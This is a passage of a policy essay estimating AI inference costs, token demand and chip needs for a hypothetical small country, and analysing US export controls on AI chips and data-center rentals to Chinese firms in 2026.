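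### How fast the cost falls

The cost of reaching a given test score with an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI study from September 2026. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, at different dates over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

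If costs fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost $77 next year and $6 the year after. But costs fall much faster for new abilities than for old ones. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium before competitors remove it.

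The estimate has at least two weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on a known test without improving it as much at real work, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Companies may also be selling at a loss, a possibility Nils Lehr raised in a comment under Roodman and Bye's article. Prices would then have fallen partly because investors were paying the difference.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from a research group at MIT, found a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year for the models that gave the best value. To estimate how much of the decline came from better software and model design, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which have thin profit margins because any host can sell them. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the price trend for those models, a gain of about threefold a year remained.

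For a country short of chips, the threefold figure is more useful than the 13-fold one. When a company cuts its profit margin, customers pay less, but the model uses the same amount of chip time.

### Why bills rise anyway

Neither estimate measures what users spend, because users move to models that score higher. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. The best models had become larger and reasoned for longer before answering. On the science test, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

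Ordinary use of AI also takes more tokens than it used to. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the Chinese computing company Infinigence AI, says in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) that an exchange with an early chatbot took a few hundred Chinese characters. With reasoning models it grew to about 10,000 tokens, and this year the average passed 50,000. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* notes that subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude often feel their credits run out sooner with each new model, even though the same work costs far less than it did last year.

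Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared the growth of demand with the growth of supply. The number of tokens Google processes was growing about tenfold a year, and an outside estimate put growth across all providers at about the same rate. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

The threefold gain from software could close most of that gap if people used it to save computing. Ten times as many tokens, each needing a third of the computing, would take 3.3 times the capacity, which is about what chipmakers add. If people instead stay with models of the same size because those models have become more capable, they will want ten times the capacity and get 3.4 times. The figures come from different studies and periods, so the close match in the first case is partly luck. But whether demand outruns falling cost seems to depend more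 on how people use the software gain than on exactly how fast costs fall.

Epoch AI also found that chips were not short for every kind of work. It estimated how many output tokens a second Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce with the open model Kimi K2.6:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
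|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding request) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent task) | 500 million |

AI providers worldwide were processing roughly 5 billion tokens a second, most of them input, so there was plenty of capacity for chat. Epoch AI then supposed that every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Those programmers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and at the longest setting the chips could not meet most of that range. The calculation assumes that nothing is saved from earlier turns, so it probably overstates how much computing long tasks need.

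### Rationing by companies that give models away

Two makers of free models have had to turn users away. Moonshot AI stopped selling new Kimi subscriptions on July 19, 2026, within three days of launching K3, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote. It kept its existing subscribers and said it would admit new ones in batches. It also began selling a separate plan for programming so that programmers, who use far more computing than people who chat, would not slow the service for everyone else.

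This is weaker evidence about free models because the halt came before Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. Nobody else could host the model at that point, as The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs* points out, so K3 was in effect a closed model for those eleven days. By October, 21 companies were selling access to it.

DeepSeek's limits are better evidence, because its models were already free to download. From November 15, DeepSeek posted notices on its free website and app blaming the limits on "insufficient computing power," Caixin reported. Users could no longer continue a long conversation after leaving it for 72 hours, and the model read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. The Korean news site OhmyNews reported that DeepSeek was steering its chips toward customers who pay by the token. Its V4.1 Flash model handled 59.2 trillion tokens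 on OpenRouter in the second week of November, four times as many as two months earlier.

DeepSeek limited use partly because its app was free, so it could not reduce demand by raising the price. Some users wrote that they would gladly pay for a subscription. The limits may not last, because DeepSeek has raised about 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) since June and will reportedly spend the largest share on its own data centers.

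Chinese companies also face American restrictions on the chips they can buy or rent, so a shortage in China doesn't prove a shortage everywhere. But Anthropic, which has far more computing power, cut usage limits on its Fable 5 model in the same week that Moonshot stopped taking subscribers. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That spending includes training as well as serving customers.

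### Prices and use in China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute that produced the price figures Global Times reported, also found that people and companies in China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026). Meanwhile, the average price nearly doubled to 13.46 yuan, still far below the 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models released this year, on the same basis.

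Customers buy more at a higher price when demand has outgrown supply or when they are buying something better. CAICT thinks both happened. World Journal's account of the institute's report, *詞元均價上漲九成* (2026), explains that business customers moved to the most capable models, which use several times as much chip time as light ones, and that there was not enough computing power to meet demand.

Some companies also raised the prices of products they already sold, and a move to better models can't explain those increases. Tencent's cloud business raised the prices of its core models by more than 430 percent in March, and Alibaba's raised the prices of some computing services by 5 to 34 percent. Zhipu's prices rose 83 percent in the first quarter while calls to its models more than quadrupled, The Business Times reported. Cui Tingting, a research manager at IDC China, attributed the cloud companies'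 increases to supply shortages.

Not all of the price increases lasted. By the end of June, cloud companies were cutting prices sharply, and JPMorgan expected the price of a token to fall by more than 40 percent over the next 12 months, according to *Token“降价潮”将席卷全球？* (宋 and 温, 2026). CAICT's speed measurements are also hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. A company short of chips can put more users into each batch and make them all wait longer, but the average Chinese model wrote 78 tokens a second in August, twice the 2025 average. Users did wait longer for an answer to begin, 1.26 seconds against 0.78, which CAICT links to larger models and longer inputs as well as heavier use.

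China's token counts are less reliable than they look. The National Data Administration, another government body, counted 140 trillion tokens a day in late March, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). Either use more than tripled in the next three months or the two bodies count differently. Their methods clearly differed for 2025, when the administration counted 21.1 quadrillion tokens and CAICT counted 2 quadrillion on public clouds. But use rose steeply by both counts. The administration's daily figure was 100 billion at the start of 2024, and CAICT found that public clouds processed as many tokens in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

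### The Jevons argument

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places. Investors now apply the idea to AI, arguing that if free models make it cheaper, people will use so much more of it that they will need at least as many chips as before.

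Whether total spending rises or falls depends on how strongly use responds to price. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold and people do 13 times as many tasks, they spend the same amount. If they do 5 times as many, spending falls by more than half, and if they do 40 times as many, it triples. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand, and the Jevons effect occurs only when it is greater than one.

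After K3's launch knocked 10 percent off Alphabet's share price, *Open-weight AI won't crimp demand for picks and shovels*, an August Wall Street Journal column carried by Hindustan Times, argued that open models need not reduce demand for computing. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, told the columnist that chip stocks had no reason to fall when open models come out. Malik Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, pointed out that a company using only open models would still have to pay for computers. Feldman has a financial interest in his view, and the column called the Jevons outcome, in which cheaper computing raises total demand, only "just as likely" as a fall in demand.

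Demand for chat probably won't outrun the falling cost of computing, because people can read only so much. An adult reading 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break would get through about 160,000 tokens, and cheaper tokens won't push anyone's reading much above that. Agents have no such limit, because they reread their own conversations at every step and a person may see only the result. Whether demand outruns falling cost therefore depends mostly on agents continuing to find work that somebody will pay for.

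If cheaper computing raises total use, as Jevons argued more efficient engines did for coal, chip sales may grow without necessarily giving the states that hold chips more bargaining power. Britain burned more coal for decades after Jevons wrote, but buyers could still get it because mine owners dug more. A country that one chip-holding state turns away is in trouble only if other suppliers are short too. A shortage would also raise chip prices, so some of the new uses would no longer be worth the money and part of the growth in demand would reverse.

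Developers also respond to high costs. OhmyNews reported that Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, scored higher on agent tests while using nearly half as many tokens per attempt, and that the cost per task fell 58 percent. On work like that, the same chips can serve about twice as many customers.

### A country of 10 million people

Suppose a country the size of Sweden, with 10 million people, runs Kimi K3 and uses an average of 5 million tokens per person per day. That is half of one long programming session like those described earlier. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about five times as much per person per day. The country would use 50 trillion tokens a day, a tenth of China's June total, with less than a hundredth of its population.

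The published costs show how many chips that takes:

tokens per chip per day = 24 × price of a chip-hour ÷ cost per token

A large cloud company that owns its chips pays $1.86 an hour for a GB200, according to SemiAnalysis. When each user gets 50 tokens a second, running K3 on that chip costs $0.11 per million tokens. Each chip therefore produces about 17 million tokens an hour, or 406 million a day, and the country needs 123,000 chips. At 150 tokens a second per user, the cost rises to $0.41 per million tokens, each chip's output falls to 109 million tokens a day, and the country needs 459,000 chips.

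Including cooling, each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, so the slow service needs about 250 megawatts and the fast one about 920. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 megawatts.

Light use takes far fewer tokens. According to Economic Daily's *“詞元”重構AI時代商業生態* (2026), writing an 800-character essay in Chinese takes 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, and analyzing a ten-page contract takes 5,000 to 10,000. This table assumes 10,000 tokens a day for light chatbot use and adds a middle case of ten exchanges a day, at the 50,000 tokens per exchange that Li described.

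| Use | Tokens per person per day | Chips, slow service | Chips, fast service | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chatbot use | 10,000 | 250 | 920 | 0.5 to 2 MW |
| Ten exchanges of current length | 500,000 | 12,300 | 45,900 | 25 to 92 MW |
| Agents | 5 million | 123,000 | 459,000 | 250 to 920 MW |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They assume a well-run data center where every chip is busy day and night. A country whose people mostly work in the daytime might need two or three times as many chips. Newer chips would reduce the number needed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.18 per million tokens for the fast service on a GB300, which costs $2.31 an hour. The agents would then need about 162,000 chips instead of 459,000.

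The chatbot row is probably the least accurate, because SemiAnalysis's speeds come from long programming sessions, while most chatbot questions are new text, which takes more computing per token. But even if each chatbot token took ten times as much computing, the country would need 2,500 to 9,200 chips, and a smaller model would handle most questions with fewer chips.

The value to this country of the 50,000 chips in the invented offer varies greatly by row. If its people only chatted, it could turn down the offer with little loss. If they had ten long exchanges a day, the chips would meet all the demand at slow speed, with spare capacity for busy hours. If they all had agents, the chips would meet about 40 percent of the demand at slow speed and 11 percent at fast speed.

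Few countries could meet the agents' needs quickly. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. This country, with about 0.1 percent of the world's people, would need 4 to 14 percent of those chips. Money would be a smaller problem, at least for Sweden. At the cloud company's costs, the slow service would cost 55 cents per person per day, or a total of $2 billion a year, and the fast one about $7.5 billion a year.

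Falling costs reduce the chips needed in every row of the table, but a country can move to a heavier use much faster than costs fall. Going from chatbots to agents multiplies the number of tokens by 500. At Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly gain from software, the number of chips needed would take more than five years to return to its starting level.

### The shortage of memory chips

High demand keeps AI chips scarce only while their makers can't expand quickly enough to meet it, and the supply of memory, one part of the chip, is slow to grow. Prices for some memory chips have more than doubled, and manufacturers have sold most of their capacity for the coming year, according to The Business Times. Ordinary computer memory has also become expensive. A kit of DDR5, the standard type in new computers, rose from $110 in May 2025 to $415 in December, according to *Is the AI compute crunch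 here* by the blogger Martin Alderson, who doesn't expect much relief until many new factories open in 2028.

Better software reduces a model's memory needs less than its computation, since even a mixture-of-experts model needs all its weights loaded. Vivek Arya, an analyst at BofA Securities, wrote that K3 needs about as much high-cost memory as an advanced open model from OpenAI, despite its efficiency. He concluded that K3's low price reflected a business decision rather than cheaper hardware.

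Agents use the most memory. Epoch AI calculates that a Kimi K2.6 conversation of about 8,500 tokens takes up some 280 megabytes of chip memory, in addition to the weights. At the same rate, an agent with 128,000 tokens of history would take up more than 4 gigabytes. The chip also has to reread that history for each new token, which makes memory speed even more of a limit.

Epoch AI's longer-run figures point the other way. The total memory speed of the world's AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year, against 3.4-fold for arithmetic. If both trends held, arithmetic would eventually become the tighter limit. But manufacturers sold most of those chips before the worst of the price increases, and the trends may not hold in a year when memory makers have sold out.

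The shortage also makes an access bargain harder to refuse. A government that turns down a shipment of data center chips may plan to run small free models on laptops and graphics cards instead, but those also need memory, and their makers compete with data centers for it. Even a rich government cannot easily pay for earlier delivery while the largest cloud companies have already reserved so much of the supply. The shortage makes installed chips more valuable, which helps the United States most. South Korea also gains because it is the main source of memory for new AI chips.

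## Whether export controls keep chips scarce for those denied them

The memory shortage makes chips expensive for every buyer. The United States can also make them scarce for particular buyers by refusing export licenses, but only if those buyers can't get the same computing power another way. Chinese companies have found several other ways since 2022. The easiest was to rent chips in other countries, which the US government tried to stop in November 2026.

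### The controls up to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits a year later and extended them to Chinese companies' branches abroad. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS began judging sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

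The rule allowing H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a given chip to China to half the number the maker ships to American customers, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Few if any H200s seem to have reached China under the rule, partly because Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy them.

### How the November rule works

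Suppose a data center company in Norway orders Nvidia servers and plans to rent some of them to a Chinese AI developer. Under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the seller must get the results of the Norwegian company's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the company can't or won't provide the results, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use, according to National Law Review (2026). If the checks show that Chinese companies will have access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the seller needs a license, and BIS decides case by case.

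A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Twelve million TPP is therefore the arithmetic performance of about 750 H100s.

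Spreading the chips over several buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the sites share work, because BIS adds up the TPP of linked data centers, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Using a middleman doesn't avoid it either, because the limit also covers a customer outside China that trains or supplies models for users there, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If the Norwegian company starts with European customers and takes on a large Chinese one two years later, it needs a license at that point, even though the chips are already in its building.

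Companies that were already renting a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license under guidance BIS released on December 1, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS has not defined "significant volume," though A&O Shearman expects it to include anything over 12 million TPP. Data centers may keep serving Chinese companies whose systems only rank products or social media posts and generate no text, images or software, as long as the exporter files some information with BIS.

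The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted especially high there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

The table combines A&O Shearman's account with the country list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The list may have changed a little since then.

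| Buyer of advanced chips | License needed? | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|---|
| Company headquartered in China, or its branch abroad | Yes | Presumes refusal, but judges H200-class chips case by case |
| Foreign data center giving Chinese companies over 12 million TPP | Yes | Case by case |
| Local company in one of the five named countries | Yes | Case by case |
| American company in one of the five | No, with monthly reports | |
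| Buyer in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kazakhstan | Yes | Presumes approval |
| Buyer in Kenya, Peru or India | No, unless it has large Chinese customers | |

### What 12 million TPP can run

Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run one copy of Kimi K3. The table shows how many copies a data center could run for Chinese companies without a license, calculated by dividing the limit of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) by the combined TPP of 64 chips. The TPP of each common chip comes from National Law Review. The last column instead uses the smaller setups of 32, 16 and 8 chips that Nvidia and Spheron described.

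| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips under the limit | 64-chip copies | Copies on the smallest setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 11 | 23 (H200) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 5 | 20 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 3 | 27 |

The older chips do best in the 64-chip column because the limit is based on arithmetic performance, not memory. An H200 has far more memory than an H100 but the same TPP, so a Chinese company renting chips to run a model rather than train one would be better off with H200s.

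Five copies can serve a fair number of people. At the slow speed in SemiAnalysis's results, 333 GB200 chips would process about 135 billion tokens a day. That would give 27,000 people agents as busy as those in the earlier example of a Sweden-sized country, or let 270,000 people have ten long exchanges a day each. China used 500 trillion tokens a day in June, so a company with a national audience would need thousands of such sites.

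The limit is much tighter for training. If a training run uses 10,000 H100s for three months (a hypothetical but modest size), the same run on 757 of them would take more than three years.

A Chinese company could try renting 300 chips at each of ten unconnected data centers. Each site would run its own copies of the model and answer its own users, though training can't work this way because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But BIS now interprets a 2023 rule as requiring a license when a Chinese company is a data center's main user, judged by a 50 percent test, so the company would apparently have to be a minority customer at every site.

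The most disputed issue is the position of BIS that renting large amounts of computing to China has been illegal since the 2023 rule. Lawyers writing in National Law Review were surprised, because BIS had never said the rule covered computing supplied as a service and had said in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce restrictions on such services. For nearly twenty years the US position had been that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A data center owner who relied on that position may now be liable for old contracts.

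The November rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips installed in Texas have not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some of these rentals under export law, but the bill still needs Senate approval. Until then, the US government depends on informal pressure of the kind that apparently made Oracle cancel its lease to Tencent.

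### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-known example of the business the rule is meant to stop. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. At the American price of a B300 server, that money would buy roughly 100,000 chips, or 450 times the new limit for Chinese customers at one site.

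American officials took a long time to act against Megaspeed. Their inquiry began in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS didn't add the company to its Entity List until late November 2026. Companies on the list need a license to buy controlled American goods, and BIS usually refuses it. Before the listing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. No court has tested that suspicion.

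The U.S. Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk" that they would pass chips to unauthorized users but did not claim that any had done so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, which owns one of the other companies, called the listing "erroneous." The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed but has not charged anyone.

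Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the US blacklisting of Megaspeed may do very little. BIS left out a footnote it normally adds for such companies, which extends the ban to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. That matters because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* mostly agrees with BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The gap probably matters only for weaker chips.

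### Empty racks in Southeast Asia

Within days of the November rule, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other companies that build servers with its chips to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It's unclear how long the halt will last, according to the Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The rule requires only a license, but when the halt began, BIS had not published instructions on how to apply for one. An executive at a cloud company in the region described the result as "sheer chaos."

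Some banks also stopped issuing about $500 million in credit to Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the law firm Dechert's advice to lenders, warns that a data center's customers, its delivery dates and the value of its chips as collateral may all now depend on a license. American companies are also exposed. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) names Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia that planned two sites in Malaysia to support OpenAI and agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta.

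Nobody seems to have measured how many chips in the region are idle, but estimates of how much computing China rents abroad give a rough upper limit. Data centers abroad provide 24 percent of China's AI computing capacity according to research cited by Indian Defense News, and a fifth according to ChinaTalk. If China's own territory has about 10 percent of the world's capacity, the rented chips add another 2.5 to 3.2 percent, or the equivalent of 430,000 to 540,000 H100s by Stanford HAI's count of the world's stock. Chinese customers will probably keep using most of these chips until the February deadline, and BIS may let some of that use continue afterward.

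If a quarter of them lost their Chinese tenants, the idle chips could do as much arithmetic as roughly 32,000 to 40,000 GB300s. That is well over half of the hypothetical 50,000-chip offer to the smaller country, if the offer consisted of GB300s. The owners would have loans to repay and would need non-Chinese tenants. A government in Jakarta or Nairobi that wants to run Kimi K3 may therefore find it easier to rent chips in 2027 than in 2026. A rule that makes chips scarcer for China could, for a while, make them cheaper for everyone else and give small countries a better alternative to an American offer. The halt on new shipments works against this, since a region that gets no new servers will eventually run short.

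### Later models from Z.ai and Moonshot

The first reported effects on Chinese developers are delays. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027.

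Chip controls explain only part of Z.ai's delay. The rule took effect on November 19, too late to explain much of the delay to a model due that month. One of the sources blamed better American defenses against distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that these defenses slow the later stages of training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks, so they affect minor releases sooner. A loss of computing power hurts pre-training, which a new flagship model needs.

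Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses everything it rents abroad. To avoid that, it has stepped up its search for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The 12 million TPP limit also applies in Europe, which restricts how much Moonshot can rent there. According to GSMinfo's Ukrainian article *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. At about $4 per chip-hour, that sum would rent some 4,000 chips for a year, at least twelve times what the new limit allows.

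Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

The delays matter outside China because Chinese companies publish most of the best free models. If Moonshot does lose its computing power abroad, a ministry in Lima that plans to download Kimi K4 may have to wait until mid-2027. Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the best closed one in early December, by Raschka's measure. If its next flagship slips by six months and nobody else publishes something as good, that gap could grow to nine months for everyone who uses free models. American export controls can thus leave other countries with worse free models, including countries with which the United States has no dispute.

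### Banned chips that reached China

Chinese companies have evaded the controls from the start. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes companies that bought banned chips through intermediaries and others, such as the speech-recognition company iFlyTek, that rented Nvidia's A100s through cloud services. It also cites reports that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory was obtaining restricted chips.

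Huawei found a way to use TSMC's factories. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made chip was found in one of Huawei's AI processors. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The November 2026 rule tightens those checks again. For chip designers in many countries, it removes two of the ways a factory could show that an advanced chip was not meant for a data center.

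Penalties for export violations usually come years after the shipments. Applied Materials sent about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026, BIS fined it $252 million, the legal maximum, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). By then the equipment had been in China for at least three years.

Prices are probably the best guide to how much the smuggling matters. Sellers in China offer B300 servers at eight times the American price, so some banned servers are clearly getting in. If large numbers were arriving, competition between sellers would have brought the price down. The size of the markup therefore suggests that the controls stop most of the supply, though these are asking prices and partly reflect the seller's risk of arrest.

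### Chips made in China

China also gets around the controls by making its own chips. The first American rules were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometers, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

Chinese companies already run many models on domestic chips. Training is harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without failing. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei's chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the next Qwen models are training on Alibaba's own chips. Chan considers a model trained entirely on Chinese chips "the real benchmark." Paul Triolo told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether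 systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. He also said that Chinese chipmakers still can't supply enough capacity for training. Moonshot's planners seem to agree, since they don't think computing power available in China could replace what the company rents abroad.

Because of this shortage, a country refused chips by Washington probably can't buy many from Huawei instead. China does not appear to export AI chips in volume. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them inside China. Output has probably grown since, but so has demand at home. Exporting Ascends would leave fewer for Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which have both turned customers away this year for lack of chips.

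DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng gave a ratio of four of Huawei's 950 chips to one GB300. At that ratio, a country that wanted Chinese chips instead of the 50,000 GB300s in the invented offer would need 200,000 of them. That is all that Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year, though he was speaking of an older model.

Small exports would be easier for China. Light chatbot use for a country of 10 million people took 250 to 920 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in the earlier estimate. That would mean at most about 3,700 Ascends, or some 37,000 if chat takes ten times as much computing as estimated. China could spare 3,700 for a friendly government without much harm to its own companies. It could compete with an American offer to countries that only want chatbots, but probably not to those that want agents.

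### Pressure on China and pressure on its landlords

Export controls give Washington power over China by slowing Chinese developers down. The controls seem to be working for now, but that power shrinks as Washington uses it. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but also expects China's industry to become less vulnerable as developers learn to use domestic chips. Zhang Yi, who founded the Chinese research company iiMedia, told AFP that the switch to domestic chips would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software work well together. Zhang may be overstating this, since Chinese companies were still trying to buy Nvidia chips this year. Still, a company that has spent a year rewriting its software for Huawei chips has less reason to want any H200s Washington might offer later.

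Countries such as Malaysia have no chip designer of their own to fall back on, and they can lose access to chips because of what their data centers' customers do. BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It has mentioned import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower export status for the whole country and Entity List entries for the companies involved as possible responses, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

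Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). After BIS listed Megaspeed, the government said it would tell data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies, and that Malaysia would not be a route around export controls. It did this to protect its data center industry, where much of the growth had come from Chinese demand.

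Cooperation can also help the five named countries win licenses. BIS considers how well a country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. In July 2026 BIS let the United Arab Emirates' government and some of its companies receive advanced AI chips without licenses, citing the country's commitment to preventing misuse, its military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest in American data centers.

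Malaysia's concessions all concern enforcing the chip controls themselves. They show that a chip-holding state can get another government to police its own data centers, which is a smaller concession than accepting limits on its own AI in return for chips.

Export controls can also hurt allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the tighter factory checks will immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers that BIS hasn't already approved. A country that sees an ally treated this way may start buying from another seller as well, if it can find one.

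Most poor countries face hardly any export controls on chips. Kenya and Peru need no license to buy the best American chips unless they rent many of them to Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Washington a say over chip sales to nearly every country, but BIS has formally repealed it. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five, but until that happens, Kenya is limited by its power grid and its budget, and Washington has no ban on sales to Kenya that it could offer to lift.

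### Weights and chips already in hand

Export controls can't stop anyone from running a model they have already downloaded on chips they already have. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), controlled the weights of only certain advanced closed models. BIS also can't switch off a server in another country. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which reminded exporters in May 2026 that overseas branches of Chinese companies needed licenses, said legitimate data center operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice."

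The November rule applies to chips already installed only when they do large amounts of work for Chinese companies or others under a US arms embargo. An owner who ignores it risks fines and losing future shipments, which is a much bigger concern for a cloud company that buys new servers every year than for a ministry with one server. The ministry needs no license anyway if it runs K3 for its own staff.

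Export controls hardly affect many companies in China. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few businesses building AI into their products train their own models, and that those that do don't need the best chips. These businesses can keep running existing free models on domestic chips or on Nvidia chips that arrived before the controls tightened.

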